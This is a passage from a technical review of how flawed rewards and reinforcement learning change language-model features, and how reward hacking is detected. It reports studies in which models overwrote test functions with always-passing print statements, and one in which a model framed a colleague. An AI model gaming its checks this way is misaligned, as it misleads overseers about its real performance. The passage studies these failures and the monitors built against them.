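One of Li and colleagues' own tests casts doubt on the variance penalty as the main explanation. Using three randomly placed tokens also limits the penalty to three predictions, but the smaller model then scored only 36.6% on maths, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. With fixed points at 20%, 50% and 80% of the answer, it scored 44.7%. Spacing and position seem to matter more than the number of tokens, which fits Li and colleagues' view that well-spaced points avoid repetitive updates. Leaving out the extra point at 95%, near the end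 of the answer, lowered accuracy to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.1% to 18.3%.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that the way a critic is trained affects its features, because the rewards and the network design stayed the same. It is less clear whether the richer features made the values more accurate, since the change in the loss could have improved both separately. The comparison also doesn't include the features' rank before training, so it can't show whether ordinary PPO compressed the features or SP³O expanded them.

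Li and colleagues plotted the actor's hidden states for only one answer. They also found that the actor's updates varied less with SP³O. Neither measurement shows whether a flat critic leaves the policy with worse features, and higher scores could come from the policy using the same features better.

Wang and colleagues tried a different critic, whose output at each token represents the change since the previous token. These outputs are added up and the total is converted into a probability of success, so a total of 0 means 50% and +2 means 88%. When they trained critics for the same fixed actor, this one predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. That improvement is tiny, but in full training runs the method beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on maths and related tests, so better tracking of values may not be the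 whole reason for the gains.

### Training without a value network

With λ = 1, the advantage of a token is R − vₜ, the answer's reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout a wrong answer, every token gets an advantage of −0.5, including those after the model had lost its chance of success. An accurate critic would give those later tokens an advantage near zero. A flat critic therefore makes PPO behave much like GRPO, which gives all the tokens in an answer the same advantage.

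GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Reward errors that favour one answer over another remain in the advantages. Suppose a reward model should give four answers scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, but gives the third one 2 because it is long and confident. The correct advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the error, they become 0, 0, +1.4 and −1.4, so GRPO reinforces the long wrong answer but neither of the correct ones.

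Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small errors. If four equally good answers score 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, the last one gets an advantage of +1.7. Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the average, gives it +0.0075.

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that PPO's value network and GRPO's sampling both get their information from the same fixed reward model, so neither adds anything new about what people prefer. They propose training a value model directly on the preference data and then freezing it. Freezing prevents the critic from drifting during training, but mistakes in the preference data would still affect its values.

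Removing the value network also removes information that a good one provides. Shen and colleagues' critic predicted fairly well how difficult each prompt was for the policy. When they trained the 35-billion-parameter model on one answer per prompt, their method averaged 80.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for the best critic-free method tested, whose performance declined after early gains. With groups of answers, their method scored 80.5, compared with 76.4 for a modern version of GRPO. In a 397-billion-parameter model, the scores were 87.3 and 85.1. The critic added 27–40% to the time per update. A critic can evidently help compare prompts even if it evaluates steps within an answer poorly.

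### How preference training changes a reward model

A reward model's features also change during its own training, before reinforcement learning starts. The standard loss is −log σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Its gradient pushes the preferred answer's final hidden state in the direction of the score layer's weights and the rejected answer's final hidden state in the opposite direction, each with strength 1 − σ(d).

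When a reward model trains on a pair of answers, the loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, with a strength that depends only on how wrong the scores are. Both answers pass through the same layers, so the two pushes nearly cancel if the answers' hidden states are nearly identical. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient for the score layer has length (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states. The paper also derives a similar upper limit for the rest of the network.

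For example, suppose the reward model ranks two pairs wrongly by the same margin, d = −1, so 1 − σ(d) is 0.73 for both. In one pair, a refusal and a harmful answer have hidden states 10 units apart, so the gradient has length 7.3. In the other, two programs differ by a single bug and have hidden states 0.5 units apart, so the gradient has length 0.37. The reward model learns 20 times less from the second pair, so its features may stay poor at separating answers that differ in a small but decisive way.

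Xie and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Among pairs with similar errors, gradients were larger when the hidden states were farther apart, and reasoning problems had the closest pairs and the weakest gradients. Their fix gives more weight to close pairs and less to distant ones. Across two models and two datasets, it raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons by 3 to 8 percentage points and overall accuracy by 1 to 2. They did not measure whether the hidden states of close pairs had moved apart.

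The scale of the hidden states also changes during training, so the fix compares each distance with a running average. Without that adjustment, one model's overall accuracy was 67.8% instead of 73.6%, which is below the 72.3% achieved with the standard loss.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied the effects of training on preference labels that are partly wrong. They trained a small reward model on human labels, used it to label new comparisons, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model often did well on new examples from the same dataset but poorly on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness. Le and colleagues suspect that training moved the larger model's features away from general ones learned in pretraining and towards details of that dataset.

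To prevent this, they added a penalty on the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen pretrained copy, similar to Moalla and colleagues' penalty on changes in an actor's features. The new penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons covering performance on the original dataset and on others. But one Qwen model trained with it was still 2.6 points less accurate than its small teacher on one of the unfamiliar datasets.

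The improvement suggests that large changes in a reward model's features can make its scores less reliable on unfamiliar answers. It doesn't show that wrong labels caused those changes, because training on a single dataset could pull the features towards that dataset even if every label were correct.

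## Hidden states of language models trained on flawed rewards

A policy that learns from a flawed reward may change internally as well as in its answers. Researchers have begun to measure these changes, but the results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a language model's hidden states depend on the text it is processing. If training makes a policy write longer or more cautious answers, its hidden states will differ even if the network would process any given text exactly as before. Second, hidden states also shift when every reward is correct. Their shift from where they were before reinforcement learning is called embedding drift, and it is evidence of damage from wrong rewards only if correct rewards would have caused less of it.

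The kind of scorer also matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned reward models and programs that score answers go wrong. A policy can earn points from a learned reward model by showing traits that people tended to like, such as an authoritative tone. A program that checks only the final result can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. A program's flaw is often a single loophole that researchers can open or close, but they can't simply switch off a learned reward model's errors, because those are spread over many answers.

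A loophole in the reward can ruin a policy's behaviour. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a faulty checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures measure only outputs, so the policy's features may not have been damaged.

### Energy loss in the final layer

The most detailed measurements with learned reward models come from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They measure the energy of a hidden state by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and define the energy loss of a layer as

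ΔE(x) = ‖h_in(x)‖₁ − ‖h_out(x)‖₁

where h_in is the hidden state that enters the layer and h_out is the one that leaves it. The energy loss of a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Energy loss measures how much the L1 norm of a hidden state falls across the final layer, not the information the state carries. Suppose a hidden state enters the layer as (3, −2, 1), with a norm of 6, and leaves as (2, −1, 0.5), with a norm of 3.5. The energy loss is 2.5. It would also be 2.5 if the state left as (−0.5, 1, 2), although that vector points in a very different direction.

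Miao and colleagues used PPO to train Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on general dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. Across models and datasets, energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during training, mostly because the norm of the layer's output fell. Earlier layers showed a similar trend, but less consistently.

To find out whether the rise was related to reward hacking, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of common hacking behaviours, such as padding and excessive caution, and asked it to label the responses. Human judges agreed with the labels more than 95% of the time. Responses labelled as hacked tended to have a higher energy loss than the same policy's other responses.

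But energy loss was generally higher after PPO than before it, including in responses that weren't hacked. There was no comparison run with accurate rewards, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from the reward model's errors and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

The excess energy loss in hacked responses could also come from their text, since a padded or overcautious answer might produce a high energy loss in any model. One could check this by feeding the hacked responses, token by token, to the pre-PPO model. If the energy loss were just as high there, the text would explain the excess. If it were high only in the trained policy, PPO would have changed how the policy's layers process the same words.

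### Energy loss and relevance to the prompt

Hacked responses often have little to do with the prompt, and Miao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. If X is the prompt and Y the response, the theorem gives an upper limit on their mutual information:

I(X;Y) ≤ (1/2σ²) · E[(ΔE(X) + α)²] + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant and α is the average L1 norm of the layer's output minus the average L1 norm of its input. When the energy loss is below −α, increasing it lowers the limit, which reduces how much the response can depend on the prompt. Above −α, increasing the energy loss raises the limit, and Miao and colleagues leave open what happens to relevance there.

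This threshold limits the theorem's usefulness. By definition, −α is the average energy loss, so the expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss across prompts. If three prompts have energy losses of 1, 2 and 3, then α is −2 and the expectation is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If training adds 10 to each, α becomes −12 and the expectation is still 0.67. The experiments found a general rise in energy loss, but such a rise doesn't lower the limit by itself. Hacked responses also tend to have above-average energy loss, and the theorem doesn't predict lower relevance on that side of the threshold.

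Another theorem in the paper's appendix limits relevance by the L1 norm of the final output, which fits the observed shrinkage better. Miao and colleagues also tested the link directly by comparing how predictable each response was with and without its context. Responses with excessive energy loss depended less on the context. This is a correlation, and a stock answer that suits almost any prompt might produce both the energy loss and the weaker dependence on context.

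### Penalising the change

Miao and colleagues' remedy, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score r:

r̂ = r − η · |ΔE_start − ΔE_policy|

The two energy losses are those of the model before reinforcement learning and of the current policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.5, a change in energy loss from 2.5 to 4.5 gives a penalty of 1.

EPPO kept energy loss down and nearly eliminated responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. InfoRM, a separate detection method, also flagged far fewer responses. For Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses in 68% of comparisons on the AlpacaFarm test set and PPO's in 12%, with the rest tied. When PPO included a common safeguard, a penalty for departing from the starting model's token probabilities, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses in 51% of comparisons and PPO's in 20%. Late in training, response quality declined under ordinary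 PPO but not under EPPO.

These are practical gains, but they don't show that shrinking hidden states cause hacking. The penalty would work even if energy loss were only a symptom of hacking, because it lowers the reward for the responses most likely to be hacked. Similarly, a length penalty discourages padding, but this doesn't show that long answers damage a network's features. GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the main quality judgements, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human judges also compared quality.

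Hidden states can also contain information that a reward model misses. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's hidden states were less similar for two responses with different preference labels than for two with the same label. The gap widened in deeper layers. They then fed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and kept updating a small part of that model during training. With a Llama3-8B policy, the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%.

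So a policy trained on imperfect scores can still have features that distinguish good responses from bad ones well enough to help correct the scorer. It is unknown whether the flawed rewards had weakened those features, because this study also had no run with accurate rewards.

### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program scored each answer, giving 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The model could overwrite the function that ran the tests in the hacking runs but not in the control runs, and no prompt suggested doing so.

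Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but their versions mostly included checks that their own code failed. After about 10 steps they shifted towards trying to solve the problems without changing the tests, but rarely succeeded because the problems were so hard. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

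The loophole was open throughout, so its existence alone doesn't explain when successful hacking began. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them without using the loophole. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, successful hacking began sooner. The effect of a flawed reward therefore depends partly on how much reward the policy can earn without exploiting the flaw.

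To look inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. In one pair, a speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, to improve a metric, or fixes the underlying problem. They used 60 pairs to compute a shortcut direction:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state at the end of the shortcut sentence in pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the one for its honest counterpart, and N is the number of pairs. The dot product of any other hidden state with d is its shortcut score. The scores ranked all 20 of the remaining pairs correctly.

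The average shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking in the hacking runs and stayed flat in the control runs. A randomly chosen hacked answer scored higher than a randomly chosen other answer 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51–57%. Directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated also followed hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

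In the control runs, reinforcement learning without the loophole did not raise the score, which makes this stronger evidence than the rise in energy loss. But the score could have risen simply because the policy wrote different answers. Wu and Tang also recomputed the directions inside the trained models, using the same sentences. With and without the loophole, the cosine similarity with the original directions was at least 0.99, an angle of about 8° or less. The models' representation of a shortcut had hardly changed, and hacking just produced more text that activated it.

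Performance on other tests also suggests that most of the features survived. After the hacking run, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of LeetCode test problems when it could no longer overwrite the tests, compared with 15.2% after the control run. But it solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, another programming benchmark, compared with 68.2% after the control run, which it could not have done if it had lost most of its programming features.

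This is a fairly clear case of a bad policy with largely intact features, but the result may not hold for learned reward models. The tests in this experiment were correct until the model overwrote them. A learned reward model gives slightly wrong scores to many different answers, and training on those scores could change the features in other ways.

### Discounting rewards with the shortcut score

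Wu and Tang used the shortcut score to change the training itself, in a method they call advantage modification. For each group of answers to the same prompt, they convert the scores to standard units, so that z = 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. In the version that worked best, an answer with a positive z has its reward r changed to

r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength. GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards.

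A successful hack that earns the full 3.5 points and has z = 1 has a σ(z) of 0.73. With α = 1, its reward falls to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 points for honest code that compiles but fails a test. With α = 2, its reward falls to −1.62. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 whenever z is positive, α = 2 makes any positive reward negative if the answer's shortcut score is above average. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between these two settings and levelled off after that. At α = 2, an honest, correct answer with a score slightly above average would also lose its reward.

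The table compares this with other remedies. Accuracy is the percentage of LeetCode test problems solved when the model can't overwrite the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
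| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method as described takes the score from the last token of the prompt, which can't be right. All the answers in a group share the same prompt, so they would all get the same score and the penalty would never apply. Presumably the code reads hidden states from the answers instead.

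### Changes of direction in the weights

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at weights instead of hidden states. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole, so the flaw was again in the training set-up, not in a learned reward model.

For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training, ΔW = Wₜ − W₀, and found its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, by singular value decomposition. When a hidden state h enters the layer, this component adds

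σ₁ · (v₁·h) · u₁

to the output. The vector u₁ is therefore the main direction in which training has moved the layer's output, and the hidden state moves that way only if h has some component along v₁.

Deng and colleagues compared u₁ at training steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the cosine similarity averaged around 0.8, an angle of about 37°. In a hacking run, it averaged roughly 0.6, an angle of about 53°. In the layers that changed most, the similarity sometimes fell below 0.1, nearly a right angle.

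Hacking runs may turn more sharply because the policy switches from one skill to another. In ordinary training, the reward rose to near 0.9 within about 50 steps as the policy learned to use the loophole. The weights may mostly reflect learning to solve problems at step 20 and learning to exploit the prompt at step 80. A policy that switched from maths to programming might turn just as sharply, even with correct rewards throughout. Deng and colleagues also describe the clean run only as one without hacking, so it may have differed in other ways.

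Their remedy is to train the model briefly on clean examples, find the main directions of that change, and restrict later updates to those directions. True performance, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505 under ordinary training and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With updates restricted to five directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. This shows that blocking most directions of change can keep a policy from learning the hack, but not that the blocked updates would have damaged its features. The work is a preliminary workshop paper on one small model.

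### Rewards for wrong answers

Some experiments use rewards that carry no useful information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Other explanations are that clipping amplifies a model's existing habits, or that the effect depends on the model's strength, and the question is still open.

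Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined a version of the same Qwen model that had been trained on incorrect rewards. They selected the test questions that it got wrong before training and right afterwards, then put the original weights back into some layers. Restoring part of layers 18–20 lowered accuracy on these questions from 98% to 86%. Doing the same to layers 21–22 lowered it by only 6 points. Accuracy on questions the model could already answer hardly changed in either case. Yan and colleagues conclude that a few middle layers trigger a mechanism for recalling memorised answers, and that the training strengthened this mechanism.

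The choice of questions weakens this result. They were supposed to be ones the original model had failed, but it scored 78% on them, so many of those failures must have been bad luck on a single attempt. The real gain was closer to 20 points than to the 98 implied by a starting score of zero.

Yan and colleagues didn't find the pattern in Llama and OLMo models trained on the same kind of reward, which suggests that the effect depends on what a model has already memorised. This comparison can't show that incorrect rewards caused the effect, because correct rewards might have changed the same layers of the Qwen model. The Qwen model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random on LiveMathBench, a test that it had probably not seen. At least some of the change therefore seems to come from the training procedure itself.

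### How far hidden states move without reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes hidden states considerably. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through several successive stages of training. After each stage, they fed the same 12,000 texts through the model, so differences in the hidden states can't come from differences in the text.

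Their effective rank uses an entropy formula and divides the result by the number of dimensions, so 1 means that the hidden states vary equally in every direction. The example from the first section, with singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, would get 0.43. They also measured how similar the hidden states were to each other on average, and how well each version of the model learned a new task with a small, fixed amount of training. One sequence gave these results:

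| Latest stage | Effective rank | Average similarity | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Maths | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Programming | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

The effective rank fell by 22% even though every stage used supervised examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. A similar fall in a policy trained on a flawed reward would therefore not, on its own, be evidence against the reward.

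Liu and colleagues argue that the narrowing makes later learning harder. The scores are consistent with this, but both columns change steadily with each stage, so anything else that builds up over training could explain the correlation. The table also covers only one training sequence in one family of models. Another sequence in the study ended with preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. This made hidden states more alike, but it doesn't show what training with a separate reward model would do.

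### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, using programs as graders. The models often learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but in only 2.5–5.5% on three others. A baseline with the same training but no working hacks also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so hacking can't explain all of it. These results may reflect a general change inside the model, but the tests didn't measure hidden states, and a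 policy can behave differently on new tasks while using the same features.

### A control run that would separate the causes

Wu and Tang's design comes closest to separating drift caused by reward errors from drift caused by reinforcement learning itself, because their two kinds of run differed only in whether the model could overwrite the tests. However, they tracked a few chosen directions, not the overall movement of the hidden states. Measuring effective rank and total drift in the same runs would separate the two causes for that loophole. No published study seems to have made the same kind of comparison for a learned reward model.

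A fuller experiment would train several copies of one model with the same prompts, algorithm and settings. One copy would get the flawed rewards and another accurate ones. A third would get random rewards with the same average and spread, to show how far the updates move the hidden states when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly uses random rewards to find out what training can bring out of a model without telling it which answers are correct. Random rewards can greatly improve Qwen models, so a Llama model would be a better choice for this experiment. GRPO or RLOO would be better than PPO, whose value network adds its own errors, such as value flattening.

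Accurate rewards are easy to provide when a program can check the answers. For questions of taste or helpfulness, nobody has the true scores, but researchers could treat a large reward model's scores as true. They would use that model to label comparisons, reverse a known share of the labels, and train a smaller reward model on the resulting labels. They would then train one policy on the large model's scores and another on the small model's.

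The starting model and all the policies should process the same texts, including answers that each policy wrote. Suppose the hidden states differ from the starting model's by an average of 10 units after training on random rewards, 22 after accurate rewards and 30 after flawed ones. Reward errors would then account for at most 8 of the 30 units, because training on accurate rewards would still have moved the hidden states by 22.

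Comparing the policies after the same number of steps could be misleading, however. A flawed reward is often easier to earn, so the policy may change faster at first. Once every answer in a group gets full marks, GRPO's advantages for that group are all zero, and its rewards no longer change the policy. A policy that reliably exploits a loophole may therefore stop changing while one learning the intended task is still improving. A fairer comparison would use points where the policies' token probabilities have moved equally far from the starting model's.

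Golechha and colleagues have published checkpoints from their experiments. If these include the baselines without working hacks, other researchers could measure the drift on shared texts without training new models.

A policy's hidden states could change more under flawed rewards than under accurate ones without losing useful information. Researchers could test this by freezing each policy's hidden layers and training a simple classifier on their activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If the classifier worked as well after flawed rewards as after accurate ones, the reward errors would have changed the features without removing the information that separates correct answers from wrong ones.

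## Tests of methods for detecting corrupted features

Training a classifier on frozen hidden layers shows what information a policy's features still contain, but it requires labelled answers. Showing that reward errors caused any loss of information also requires a second run with better rewards. Developers usually have neither, so they want detectors that work during a single run. Existing detectors differ most in their inputs. Some measure the overall shape of a network's features, some use the reward model's encoding of finished answers, and some search the policy's activations for patterns that accompany reward hacking.

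### Measures of the whole network

Effective rank, dead units, the size of the pre-activations and tests of fitting new targets all describe a network at one moment. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares its features with those of an earlier checkpoint. Researchers feed the same texts through both versions, subtract each feature's average, and stack the results into matrices X and Y with one row per text. Then

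CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale. It is 0 if no feature in one set correlates with any feature in the other. Liu and colleagues use it to compare each checkpoint with both the starting model and the previous stage of training.

CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a model's hidden states vary along two uncorrelated directions, one for the length of an answer, with a standard deviation of 10, and one for its accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1. If training erases the accuracy direction and leaves length alone, the hidden states no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but CKA is still 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100), or 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1.

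Large changes in activations can also be harmless. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, using GRPO and correct rewards. Accuracy rose from 69% to 84%, and the weights changed by only about 0.03%. But when the original and trained models processed the same correct answers, their activations differed by up to 25% in the last layer. A detector that flagged activation changes above 10% would have raised a false alarm.

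The same experiment shows why random noise is a poor baseline. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep activations about 100 times less than training did, so any successful training would look like damage in comparison.

The other measures have false alarms and blind spots of their own, as the results in earlier sections show:

| Measure | Warning sign | Example of a false alarm | Example of a miss |
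|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Features use fewer directions | Falls during supervised fine-tuning, with no reward involved | Stayed high in co-adapted networks that played badly |
| Dead units | Units output zero for every input | Differences in dormant units between Atari agents did not track their scores | Tanh networks can lose rank without any |
| Pre-activation norm | Inputs to the last hidden layer's units grow | Grew in every PPO task tested, including those where the policy survived | Stays the same if the pre-activations only rotate |
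| Target-fitting test | The network fits new targets less well | On Phoenix, critics lost more capacity when their actors survived | Success on arbitrary targets doesn't show that the features suit the task |
| CKA with an earlier checkpoint | Similarity falls | Can fall when a network learns something useful | Barely changes if a small but important direction disappears |

The methods also differ in how early they reveal a problem. In Moalla and colleagues' PPO runs, growing pre-activations were an early sign but poorly predicted which runs would fail. The actor's capacity loss became a clear warning sign only around the collapse, when it was nearly too late to act.

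Combining measures helps with some of these problems. Liu and colleagues report effective rank alongside the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the features along their main directions. Effective rank is more sensitive to low-variance directions and the participation ratio to high-variance ones, so a change in only one measure indicates which directions changed. They also measure prompts and the early and late parts of answers separately, because training might make the hidden states at the ends of answers more uniform without changing those of the prompts.

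But even together, these measures can't reveal that a policy has learned the wrong task. Detecting that requires some information about what its outputs or activations mean.

### Outliers in a reward model

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for reward hacking in the hidden layers of InfoRM, a specially built reward model. Miao also led the energy-loss study, which measured the policy's final layer.

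InfoRM inserts a bottleneck between the language model and the score. An encoder turns each answer into a short vector s, with 128 or 256 entries, and a small network computes the reward from it. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry, and training draws s at random from that distribution. The loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + β · (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

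Each KL term measures how far an answer's distribution is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. An entry that always has this standard distribution adds nothing to the loss and carries no information. An entry with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 has a KL of ½(2² + 0.1 − 1 − ln 0.1) = 2.7, which adds 0.27 to the loss at the recommended β of 0.1. Keeping that entry's information lowers the total loss only if it reduces the ranking loss by more than 0.27.

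The bottleneck seems to remove some misleading information. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on new examples from the training datasets, but more accurate on an unfamiliar benchmark, RewardBench (68.7% against 64.9%). Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote considerably shorter answers. But the bottleneck can't remove every bias. If the people who labelled the data consistently preferred longer answers, length would help predict their choices, so training would favour keeping it in the encoder's output.

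To detect hacking, Miao and colleagues first encode answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For each answer from the trained policy, they then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

A deviation adds more to this distance if it lies in a direction where the original answers hardly varied. If the original answers follow a normal distribution, D² has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as s has entries. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if its D² is in the top 1% of this distribution. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

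With only two entries, the 1% threshold for D² is 9.21. Suppose the original answers have a mean of (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation:

| Answer | Encoding s | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | Chance of a value this large | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 16/4 = 4 | 13.5% | No |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 | 0.03% | Yes |

Answer A is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the original answers often vary that much along the first entry and almost never reach 2 along the second. In Miao and colleagues' tests, neither ordinary distance nor cosine distance separated hacked answers from normal ones.

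Even if training changes nothing, about 1% of answers will exceed the threshold, so 1,000 normal answers should produce about 10 flags, give or take 3. A MOP of 1% is therefore no evidence of hacking. Sixty flags in 1,000 answers would be strong evidence that the answers have changed, although about 10 of those flags could still be chance. The true baseline could be above 1% because Miao and colleagues discard extreme answers from the reference set to make it closer to a normal distribution, which also shrinks the estimated spread and makes new answers look more unusual. A developer can check the baseline by computing the MOP on fresh answers from the original model.

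To test the method, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as hacked if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers were clear outliers, while the normal ones overlapped with the original answers. They present this evidence mainly as plots and don't report a false-alarm rate to compare with other detectors.

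The MOP can warn of hacking early enough to be useful. It stayed low at first and then rose sharply. With Llama2-7B, stopping training on a standard reward model at that point gave better answers than training with the common penalty on changes in token probabilities. Monitoring still requires InfoRM, however, because outliers in the standard reward model's hidden layers did not reliably correspond to hacking.

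Miao and colleagues also use the distance during training, in a method called IBL, which subtracts γD from each reward. With γ = 0.1, answer B loses 0.4 points. With Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers trained with this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the answers trained on InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. The MOP also stayed low with the penalty, but the policy was trained to keep this distance small, so the MOP is weak evidence of less hacking, and GPT-4's labels and preferences are better evidence.

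InfoRM computes distances from an encoding of the policy's text and does not use the policy's features. Two policies that write the same answer get the same distance, even if one has badly damaged hidden layers. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) can therefore show that a policy's outputs have changed, but not that its features have.

InfoRM can also miss errors that it shares with the reward used in training. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking points out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If InfoRM encodes both in the same way, they will be equally far from the original model's answers, and the fabricated proof won't stand out. GPT-4's labels don't test for this, because they cover repetition, caution and relevance, and a convincing wrong answer could pass on all three. InfoRM can also raise a false alarm if the policy learns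 to write good answers that are unlike anything the original model wrote.

### Monitors that read the policy's activations

Several teams have trained classifiers to recognise reward hacking from a policy's hidden states, which can contain information that never appears in the answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on examples of hacking. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding model whose prompts encouraged shortcuts. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) built a monitor before reinforcement learning and tested it on the hacking that followed.

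Most of the results use AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen hacked example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. Wilhelm and colleagues use F1, which is high only if a monitor finds most of the hacked answers and raises few false alarms.

| Monitor | Examples used to build it | Hacking used to test it | Result |
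|---|---|---|---|
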